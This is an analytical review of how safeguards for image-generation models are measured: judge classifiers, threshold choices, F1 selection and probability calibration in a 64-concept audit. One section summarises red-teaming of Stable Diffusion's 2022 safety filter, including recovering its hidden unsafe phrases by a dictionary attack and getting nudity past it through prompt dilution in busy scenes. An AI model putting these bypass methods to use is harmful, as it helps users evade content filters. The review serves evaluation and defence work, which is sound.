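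Tests of modified versions of UVR give a rough check on false alarms. Adding noise at every step brought the harm rate for blood down to 8.3 percent, so CLIP can't have flagged bloodless images very often, at least in that version. For weapons, no version got below 35.5 percent, which is high enough that CLIP could be flagging soldiers and hunters whether or not they hold a gun. Generating such scenes without weapons and counting how many score above 0.25 would show whether it does.

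### Which body parts count

For nudity, Yang and colleagues use NudeNet with a minimum confidence of 0.65. Their list of body parts has exposed breasts and genitalia of both sexes. It omits buttocks, but their results count them separately, so it is unclear whether an image that shows only buttocks counts as harmful. Detect-and-Guide's totals include buttocks, while the original tests of Safe Latent Diffusion counted only genitalia.

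The choice of which body parts count as nudity affects how well a safeguard appears to work. Male chests made up a large share of the detections that remained after Detect-and-Guide, so excluding them would make the method look more effective. Many operators would consider that narrower definition of nudity the better one.

### Stable Diffusion's filter in 2022

CLIP cut-offs for separate concepts go back at least to the safety filter released with Stable Diffusion in 2022. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out what the filter covered. Its design is now dated, but it had several of the weaknesses of later judges.

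The filter turned each finished image into a CLIP vector of 768 numbers and computed its cosine similarity to 17 stored vectors, each representing an unsafe phrase. Every phrase had its own cut-off, from 0.18 for "sexual" and 0.19 for "nude" to 0.21 for "sex" and 0.22 for the highest. If the image exceeded any of them, the user saw a black square. Three further vectors represented children. An image close to one of these lowered all 17 cut-offs by 0.01, so the developers evidently thought a step of that size worth making. (The paper's pseudocode prints this adjustment the other way round from its text.)

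The developers published the vectors and cut-offs but not the phrases, and they did not explain the values. Rando and colleagues used a dictionary attack to recover 15 of the 17 phrases exactly and come close on the other two. They ran common English words, lists of offensive terms and names of body parts through the same CLIP model and looked for exact matches. Computing the similarities took about a minute on one graphics card.

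All 17 phrases concerned nudity or sex. In the paper's tests, the filter let through images of people being killed, including children. Adjusting the cut-offs could not have fixed this, because the filter had no vector for violence or gore.

The filter also missed nudity in busy scenes. Asking for a billboard of a naked man above a street produced explicit images that passed the filter about half the time. Rando and colleagues call this prompt dilution. One vector has to summarise the whole image, so unrelated detail moves that vector away from "nude". They suggested cutting the image into segments and checking each one, much as later safeguards score separate locations. UVR's judge also compares whole images with a phrase, so it could miss a small weapon in a crowded scene for the same reason.

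False alarms depended on the person in the prompt. The filter blocked 8 of 15 images of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the prompt used Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman" instead. CLIP placed pictures of Trump close to the phrase "nsfw". Raising the cut-off for "nsfw" would have allowed those pictures, but also more real nudity.

### Judges that recognise some harms better than others

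*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight image safety classifiers on about 10,000 images in 11 categories of harm. Roughly half the images came from the web and half from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images. Three of the researchers labelled the images by hand and agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

The table gives F1 scores for Q16 and for GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that was the best classifier overall. F1 combines the share of flagged images that are unsafe with the share of unsafe images that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

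| Category | Q16, all images | Q16, AI-generated | GPT-4V, all images | GPT-4V, AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Harassment | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Self-harm | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Violence | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Illegal activity | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Sexual | not covered | not covered | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Shocking | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

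NudeNet scored 0.62 on sexual images, lower than Stable Diffusion's old filter, which scored 0.79. Many safeguard papers use Q16 and NudeNet together, and this pair scored 0.67 over the categories it covers.

Hate has the lowest score in three of the four columns, but F1 exaggerates the gap. On hate, Q16 missed 31 percent of the unsafe images and flagged 17 percent of the safe ones, while GPT-4V missed 14 percent and flagged 43 percent. These rates are consistent with the F1 scores only if about one in six images in the category was actually hateful. When unsafe images are that rare, false alarms make up a large share of the flagged images, which lowers F1. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe images, the same error rates would give both classifiers an F1 of about 0.75.

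The errors themselves are still large enough to distort a harm rate. If a judge has hit rate $h$ and false-positive rate $f$, and the true harm rate is $r$, the measured rate is

$$r_{\text{measured}} = h\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

Suppose a safeguard cuts the share of images that are truly hateful from 50 to 10 percent, a relative fall of 80 percent. With Q16's error rates, the measured share falls from 43 to 22 percent, a relative fall of 49 percent. With GPT-4V's error rates, it falls from 64 to 47 percent, a relative fall of 27 percent. Even if a safeguard removed every hateful image, Q16 would still label 17 percent of images hateful and GPT-4V would label 43 percent. A concept that the judge recognises poorly will therefore look hard to regulate, however well the safeguard works.

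Q16's errors don't explain SAeUron's poor result on hate. With Q16's error rates, a true fall of 20 points would still be measured as about 11, but the measured rate did not fall at all. This comparison is approximate, because Q16 may do worse on SAeUron's images than it did here.

Qu and colleagues found 58 hateful images that both Q16 and GPT-4V classified as safe, including a tattooed swastika and an antisemitic cartoon widely shared as a meme. If either model were the judge, a safeguard that left such symbols in its images would be counted as having removed them.

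Classifiers trained on photographs are also less reliable on images in art styles. Qu and colleagues took unsafe photographs that NudeNet, Q16 and a third classifier had recognised, used Stable Diffusion to redraw them as oil paintings, and discarded any whose content had changed. The classifiers generally recognised fewer of the images as the style got stronger. UVR's main nudity test combines unsafe subjects with styles such as oil painting and claymation, so NudeNet may have missed nudity both with and without the safeguard.

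The instructions given to a judge model work as a kind of cut-off, although they contain no number. GPT-4V's overall F1 was 0.61 when the prompt just asked whether an image was safe, 0.68 when the prompt included a definition of the harm, and 0.71 when it also told the model to ignore its own definition. Newer vision-language models may well do better than GPT-4V, but the wording of the instructions probably still matters.

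### Four labels instead of two

For EBSG, Kil and colleagues use the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge. Its four labels ("safe", "partial", "full" and "not relevant") have different definitions for each harm. For nudity, an image is "not relevant" if no recognisable person remains in it.

Twenty people provided 1,662 labels to check the judge. The judge's labels matched theirs on 93 percent of sexual images, 90 percent of violent images and 88 percent of images showing illegal activity. Agreement was lower for self-harm (82 percent), hate (79 percent), shocking images (76 percent) and harassment (70 percent). Each figure comes from only about 40 images, so the gap between sexual content and hate could be partly due to chance, though the gap between sexual content and harassment is probably real. Disagreements over whether an image is "safe" or "partial" don't affect the success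 rate.

The last label exists because a judge that only checks for harm will pass an image with nothing recognisable in it. In *ASCG*, Kil and colleagues test RECE, a method that edits a model's weights, and report that NudeNet flagged only 11.4 percent of its images on Ring-a-Bell, one of the best results in the comparison. Qwen3-VL found no full violations, but it labelled 45.6 percent of the images not relevant. Even if these include every image NudeNet flagged, at least 34 percent of RECE's images were irrelevant and still passed NudeNet.

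### Two judges on the same images

ASCG has the opposite problem, and its results depend heavily on the judge. The classifier that steers its images towards clothing was also trained on pictures of clothed people with artificial colour blotches, a separate class meant to help it detect damage from overly strong guidance.

| Prompt set and model | NudeNet flags | Qwen3-VL: full | Qwen3-VL: partial | Qwen3-VL: full or partial |
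|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA, unprotected | 94.5% | 76.8% | 14.6% | 91.4% |
| MMA, ASCG | 87.9% | 40.7% | 42.8% | 83.5% |
| Ring-a-Bell, unprotected | 68.4% | 74.7% | 10.1% | 84.8% |
| Ring-a-Bell, ASCG | 69.6% | 8.9% | 44.3% | 53.2% |
| UnlearnDiff, unprotected | 64.1% | 43.0% | 33.8% | 76.8% |
| UnlearnDiff, ASCG | 69.7% | 9.9% | 47.9% | 57.8% |

When NudeNet is the judge, ASCG slightly improves safety on MMA and slightly worsens it on the other two sets. When Qwen3-VL is the judge, ASCG removes nearly half of the full violations on MMA and more than three quarters on the other two sets.

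On MMA, most of the disagreement is about partial violations. If these count as harm, the fall is 8 points by Qwen3-VL's labels, close to the 7 points by NudeNet's. ASCG mostly turns full nudity into partial nudity there, and Kil and colleagues count partial violations as successes. Like a judge's cut-off, that decision can change which method scores higher. ASCG's success rate on MMA is 59 percent, against 49 percent for Safe Latent Diffusion's Max configuration. If only safe images counted, Max would lead by 28 percent to 16.

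Partial violations can't explain the gap between NudeNet and Qwen3-VL on the other two sets. On Ring-a-Bell, NudeNet flags 69.6 percent of ASCG's images, while Qwen3-VL finds any violation in only 53.2 percent. So at least 16 percent of the images are ones that NudeNet flags and Qwen3-VL rates safe or irrelevant. Kil and colleagues argue that NudeNet mistakes swimwear and sports clothes for nudity, and show examples. This is plausible, since a method that dresses nude figures could easily produce such images. NudeNet also misses some real nudity, since it flags fewer of the unprotected Ring-a-Bell images than Qwen3-VL puts in the full category.

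I would trust Qwen3-VL more on nudity because its judgments agreed with people's. But that check covered only 43 sexual images, and the same researchers proposed this judge and built the methods that do well under it.

Papers that use the same judge can still report different numbers. On Ring-a-Bell, the unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a success rate of 21.5 percent in the ASCG paper and 45.6 percent in the EBSG paper. The judge probably isn't the cause, because the two papers report identical results for several other methods. It seems more likely that they used different images for the unprotected model, but the gap is large even for a set as small as 79 prompts. This discrepancy affects any claim about how much a safeguard improves on having none.

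### Comparing methods and comparing concepts

Yang and colleagues keep their CLIP cut-offs fixed for all methods so that the comparison is fair, and this works well for a single concept. If every method is tested on the same weapon prompts with the same cut-off of 0.25, an arbitrary cut-off affects them all. In the worked example, UVR reduces weapons at all three cut-offs, though by different amounts. But fixed cut-offs don't make UVR's 40 percent for weapons comparable with its 33 percent for blood, because 0.25 on the weapons scale isn't necessarily equivalent to 0.24 on the blood scale.

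The defence is weaker when methods fail in different ways. Suppose method X removes the weapon from 70 of 100 images and leaves the other 30 unchanged, with scores of 0.27. Method Y blurs every weapon a little, so all 100 images score 0.245. Lowering the cut-off from 0.25 to 0.24 raises Y's harm rate from 0 to 100 percent, while X's stays at 30 percent. RECE and ASCG are a real pair of this kind, since NudeNet rates RECE much higher on Ring-a-Bell, while Qwen3-VL gives ASCG the higher success rate, 84 percent against 54.

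Researchers could address much of this problem by reporting harm rates at several cut-offs, which requires no new images. Readers could then see whether a ranking changes when the cut-off moves by 0.01. Comparing concepts takes more work, because each concept's cut-off has to correspond to the same human judgement. One audit of 64 concepts fits each concept's cut-off to human labels. To do the same for UVR's three CLIP cut-offs, people would need to label a few hundred finished images per concept, including harmless ones that resemble it, such as soldiers without guns and spilled ketchup.

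## A concept-level audit with 64 concepts and a cut-off for each

*Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate judge cut-off to human labels for each of 64 concepts, instead of choosing the cut-offs heuristically. The audit scores only finished images, so it has no score maps or localization thresholds. It is useful here because it shows how much labelled data a separate cut-off for each concept needs.

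The concepts form four groups of 16: identity-related, copyright-sensitive, unsafe and benign. Xu and colleagues tested them on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the larger SDXL. They requested each concept through two channels, ordinary words and a learned embedding. The embedding is a vector trained on example pictures that works like a new word in the prompt, so it can call up a concept that the prompt never names. The requests came in standard, shifted (reworded) and obfuscated (disguised) forms.

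The audit used the same 50 random seeds to generate 50 images for each combination of concept, model, channel and prompt type. A concept counted as present in an image if the image's CLIP cosine score reached that concept's cut-off. If 12 of the 50 images pass, the measured frequency is 24 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 14 to 37 percent.

The human labels cover 3,840 images, 60 per concept, with half from each channel. Xu and colleagues used 2,688 of them for fitting and held out the other 1,152. They have no record of who labelled the images or how often the labellers agreed, so they treat the labels as a reference rather than as ground truth.

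### Choosing a cut-off by F1

For each concept, Xu and colleagues chose the cut-off with the highest F1 on the development labels. With $tp$ for images correctly flagged, $fp$ for images wrongly flagged and $fn$ for images missed,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,tp}{2\,tp + fp + fn}$$

The table shows the selection for an invented concept with 42 labelled images, 12 of which show it.

| Cut-off | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | F1 |
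|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.22 | 11 | 7 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.23 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 0.24 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0.59 |

The rule gives a cut-off of 0.23, which depends on the mix of images as well as on the judge. With four times as many harmless images and the same error rates, F1 would be 0.59 at 0.23 and 0.67 at 0.24, so the rule would give 0.24.

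Maximising F1 also sets different standards for different concepts. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that if the scores are accurate probabilities, the best cut-off is half the highest F1 that the classifier can reach. If CLIP's best F1 for a concept is 0.9, the rule flags images with at least a 45 percent chance of showing it, but if the best F1 is 0.5, a 25 percent chance is enough. The rule therefore flags doubtful images more readily for concepts that CLIP recognises poorly, which can make those concepts look more common than they are.

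In the extreme case, where the scores carry no information, flagging everything gives the highest expected F1. Lipton and colleagues saw something close to this when they assigned subject terms to biomedical articles. They chose the cut-off with the highest F1 for each term, and this assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles.

### Forty-two labels per concept

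Each concept has 42 of the 2,688 development labels, 21 from each channel. Its single cut-off applies to both channels and all three models, so these few images have to represent quite different kinds of picture.

In the invented example, changing one label can move the cut-off. Suppose a second labeller decides that one image scoring between 0.23 and 0.24 does not show the concept after all. F1 drops to 0.75 at 0.23 and rises to 0.80 at 0.24, so the cut-off becomes 0.24. The judge then flags 21 percent of the 42 images instead of 31 percent.

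The error rates at a given cut-off are also uncertain. Catching 10 of 12 positive images gives a hit rate of 83 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 55 to 95 percent. The uncertainty is greater for rare concepts. If the human labels follow the frequencies that the judge later measured, about 16 of the 42 images show an average target concept (one from the three groups other than benign), but only about three show an average benign concept, so few that one unusual image can determine the cut-off.

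Choosing a cut-off by its F1 score can favour a value that did well only by chance, as can UVR's threshold search. Lipton and colleagues call this the winner's curse. Xu and colleagues could have checked for it with the held-out labels, but they used those labels only to test probabilities, and they report no F1 for any concept.

They did try another rule, which sets each cut-off so that 5 percent of the harmless development images pass. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with standard prompts, the gap between the two channels changed only from 25 to 24 points, and it did not change in two other comparisons. Averages over dozens of concepts are thus fairly stable, but a single concept's frequency may still be well off, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average.

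### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

A cut-off gives only a yes or no, but an operator may want a probability, for example so that a human can review images with a 30 to 70 percent chance of being unsafe. A CLIP score of 0.24 does not mean a 24 percent chance, so the operator needs probability calibration, which fits a function from scores to probabilities. Xu and colleagues tried two standard calibration methods.

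Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the labelled scores:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ar+b)}}$$

Here $r$ is the raw score, $q$ is the probability, and $a$ and $b$ are the fitted slope and offset. With $a = 100$ and $b = -23$, a score of 0.21 becomes 12 percent, 0.23 becomes 50 percent and 0.25 becomes 88 percent.

Isotonic regression requires only that a higher score never gets a lower probability. It sorts the images by score and averages neighbouring labels wherever they break that order. If five images in rising order of score have the labels no, no, yes, no and yes, the third and fourth are out of order. Averaging them gives probabilities of 0, 0, 50, 50 and 100 percent.

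Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so it needs less data, but its fixed shape can be wrong. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) shows a case where it made some probabilities less accurate. Isotonic regression can fit almost any rising curve, so it can also fit the noise in a small sample. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2012) compared the two methods on eight prediction problems and found that Platt scaling did better with fewer than about 2,000 labelled cases.

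### One map for all concepts

Xu and colleagues fitted a separate cut-off for each concept, but all concepts share the same calibration maps, one of each type per channel. Each map is therefore fitted to 1,344 labels from all 64 concepts. A map for a single concept in one channel would have only 21 labels, and with so few, isotonic regression would mostly fit noise.

Pooling also relies on a given score implying the same probability for every concept, which separate cut-offs do not require. Suppose a cosine of 0.24 means an 80 percent chance of nudity but a 20 percent chance of a weapon, and equal numbers of images get this score for each concept. The pooled map gives 50 percent for both. It would appear perfectly calibrated when tested on all these images together, because half of them show the concept they were scored for. But an operator who blocks at 60 percent would let through all the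 nudity at this score, and one who blocks at 40 percent would block every image scored for weapons, even though four-fifths of them contain no weapon.

Fairness research has studied the same weakness. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) points out that probabilities can be right on average for a large group but wrong for people within it. Its remedy, multicalibration, requires accurate probabilities in every subgroup from a chosen collection. Applied to this audit, it would require accurate probabilities for each concept.

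Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, showed that a single threshold for all classes can come close to its target overall but miss it widely for some classes. They used conformal prediction, which gives each image a set of possible labels and picks a threshold so that the set contains the right label at a chosen rate. With one threshold for all classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection, and a target of 90 percent, the set contained the right label for 89.8 percent of images overall, but for 99.2 percent of flamingos and 50.8 percent of water jugs.

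Separate thresholds may not be better than a shared one when labels are scarce. Ding and colleagues calculate that with ten examples of a class, a threshold aimed at 90 percent has an 11 percent chance of achieving less than 80 percent. They instead group classes with similar score distributions and fit one threshold per group, which often did better than using a single threshold for all classes or a separate one for each. The audit could do the same, perhaps with one map for cartoon characters and another for weapons. It could also keep one Platt curve but give each concept its own offset $b$, which would add only one number per concept.

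The held-out set is too small to show how much error the pooled maps hide for individual concepts. Xu and colleagues divide its 1,152 images into six slices of 192, which leaves about three images per concept in each slice. They describe the resulting errors as pooled diagnostics, not as estimates of each concept's risk.

### Frequencies by concept group

The table shows how often the judge found the requested concept with standard prompts and no safeguard.

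| Concept group | SD 1.5, words | SD 1.5, embedding | SD 2.1, words | SD 2.1, embedding | SDXL, words | SDXL, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-related | 31% | 57% | 26% | 50% | 19% | 43% |
| Copyright-sensitive | 27% | 52% | 22% | 45% | 16% | 39% |
| Unsafe | 38% | 64% | 31% | 58% | 24% | 49% |
| Benign | 7% | 10% | 6% | 9% | 5% | 8% |

Embeddings produced the target concepts far more often than words did, in every group and on every model. This comparison is more reliable than one between concepts, because both channels use the same cut-off for a given concept. If, in both channels, CLIP wrongly flags 10 percent of images without the concept and misses 20 percent of those with it, the measured gap of 26 points for unsafe concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 corresponds to a true gap of 37 points. If CLIP's error rates differ between channels, the measured gap could be too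 large or too small. The text around the request also differs between channels, so the embedding may not account for all of the gap.

The differences between groups are harder to trust. Unsafe concepts score 8 to 13 points higher than copyright-sensitive ones, but F1 cut-offs aren't equally strict for every concept. The benign row is also puzzling. The judge finds benign concepts in at most 10 percent of images, although a model asked for a harmless object should usually draw it, and the paper doesn't explain why the rate is so low.

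Xu and colleagues also emphasise that in every model and channel, some concepts have far higher frequencies than the median. This is probably true, but misplaced cut-offs and samples of 50 images would also widen the spread of measured frequencies. The paper reports no cut-off or frequency for any single concept, so readers can't tell, for example, whether nudity and weapons needed different cut-offs.

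The audit includes one safeguard, which Xu and colleagues treat as a black box because they have no record of its parts. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it lowered the frequencies of the three target groups by 52 to 58 percent for words and by 48 to 50 percent for embeddings. These reductions vary much less than those for nudity, blood and weapons under UVR, perhaps because each figure averages 16 concepts. In a separate test with prompts written to get around the safeguard, the judge found unsafe concepts in 13 percent of images when the prompts used standard wording and 21 percent when they used obfuscated wording.

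Xu and colleagues measured side effects on another 20 harmless concepts by averaging the drop in how often each appeared. On standard prompts, the loss was 3.1 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1.6 points for SDXL. Their formula counts drops but ignores rises, so chance alone produces some loss. Chance would produce about 2.0 and 1.7 points, respectively, if these concepts start at the same frequencies as the other harmless ones and the images before and after are independent. Shared seeds should make the chance loss smaller, but the side effects are still uncertain.

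### Calibration errors and changed decisions

For expected calibration error, images are grouped into ten bins by predicted probability. The error is the average difference between a bin's mean prediction and the share of its images that people labelled positive, weighted by the number of images in each bin. Lower is better. A policy threshold is the probability at which an operator would act on an image. The last two columns show the largest share of images for which isotonic calibration changed the decision, and the policy threshold where this happened.

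| Held-out slice | Raw scores | Isotonic | Platt | Most decisions changed | Policy threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, words, standard | 0.114 | 0.051 | 0.072 | 12.3% | 0.50 |
| SD 1.5, embedding, standard | 0.143 | 0.064 | 0.089 | 14.7% | 0.55 |
| SD 2.1, words, shifted | 0.129 | 0.061 | 0.081 | 13.1% | 0.50 |
| SD 2.1, embedding, obfuscated | 0.176 | 0.081 | 0.107 | 16.9% | 0.60 |
| SDXL, words, standard | 0.091 | 0.039 | 0.057 | 9.7% | 0.45 |
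| SDXL, embedding, obfuscated | 0.161 | 0.074 | 0.099 | 15.1% | 0.55 |

Both methods reduced the error in every slice, and isotonic regression reduced it more each time, even though each map had only 1,344 labels, a range in which Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that Platt scaling did better. The remaining isotonic errors are about as small as this test can measure, because with only 192 images even perfect probabilities would give an error of roughly 0.04 to 0.07 by chance, depending on how many bins contain images.

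Calibration matters most near the policy threshold. If calibration moves an image's probability from 0.46 to 0.57, the decision changes for an operator who acts at 0.50 but not for one who acts at 0.30. Isotonic calibration changed 5 to 10 percent of decisions, averaged over all thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. Xu and colleagues stress that this figure does not measure how many decisions improved.

The peaks are at higher thresholds than expected. CLIP cosines for matching images and texts are usually around 0.3, so raw scores should almost never reach a policy threshold of 0.50. Above the highest raw score, calibration can change a decision only by lifting an image's score over the threshold, and the number of such images can only fall as the threshold rises. The peak should therefore come below 0.45. Perhaps the raw scores in this audit were on a wider scale than ordinary cosines. Five of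 the six peak percentages don't correspond to a whole number of images out of 192, so they are best read as approximate.

### The same concept with different prompts

Xu and colleagues tested shifted and obfuscated prompts with maps they had fitted on a mixture of prompt types. They explicitly do not claim that a map fitted only on standard prompts would transfer.

Such a map could fail even if CLIP scored every picture equally well. Suppose standard prompts produce the concept in half of images, and an image that scores 0.24 has a 50 percent chance of containing it. If disguised prompts produce the concept in only 20 percent of images, and the scores of images with and without it are distributed as before, an image that scores 0.24 has a 20 percent chance of containing it. The cut-off that gives the best F1 would also rise, as it did in the example with more harmless images.

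*Disciplined Diffusion*, from May 2026, tests whether prompts also affect a trigger threshold. The safeguard compares each prompt with its 11 nearest neighbours among stored harmful prompts and among stored benign ones. A small classifier turns the two comparisons into a score between 0 and 1, which the safeguard checks against the threshold to decide whether to clean up the image. The paper tests five thresholds on four sets of prompts. All four sets target sexual content, so the concept stays nearly constant while the wording varies. The table gives the share of prompts whose final image the judge, Stable Diffusion's original safety filter, still classified as harmful.

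| Prompt set | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world prompts | 14% | 16% | 19% | 18% | 18% |
| Adversarial, ordinary words | 18% | 19% | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Adversarial, nonsense words | 20% | 22% | 21% | 19% | 24% |
| Large explicit set | 17% | 16% | 16% | 17% | 20% |

The best threshold is 0.05 for the first two sets, 0.20 for the nonsense words, and 0.10 or 0.15 for the explicit set. The paper adopts 0.05, which has the lowest average, and suggests that scores for prompts with nonsense words are distributed differently.

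The flag rates, meaning the share of prompts that the safeguard acts on, cast doubt on that explanation. For nonsense words, the flag rate is 99 percent at every threshold from 0.05 to 0.20, so the safeguard treats almost exactly the same prompts each time. The threshold can't explain most of a change from 22 to 19 percent, and random variation between generated images is a more likely cause. For real-world prompts, the flag rate falls from 98 to 91 percent as the threshold rises, and more harmful images remain, as one would expect if the threshold matters. (The paper's formula sends prompts that score *below* the threshold to the safeguard, which would make flag rates rise, but its text and results go the other way.)

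The sweep is weak evidence that each prompt set needs its own threshold, since 0.05 is within a point of the best result on all four sets. EBSG's tuned settings are consistent with the paper's claim, with a trigger of 0.50 for ordinary sexual prompts and 0.60 for adversarial ones. *Disciplined Diffusion* also leaves harmless prompts out of the sweep, so an operator can't tell how many the safeguard would alter at 0.05.
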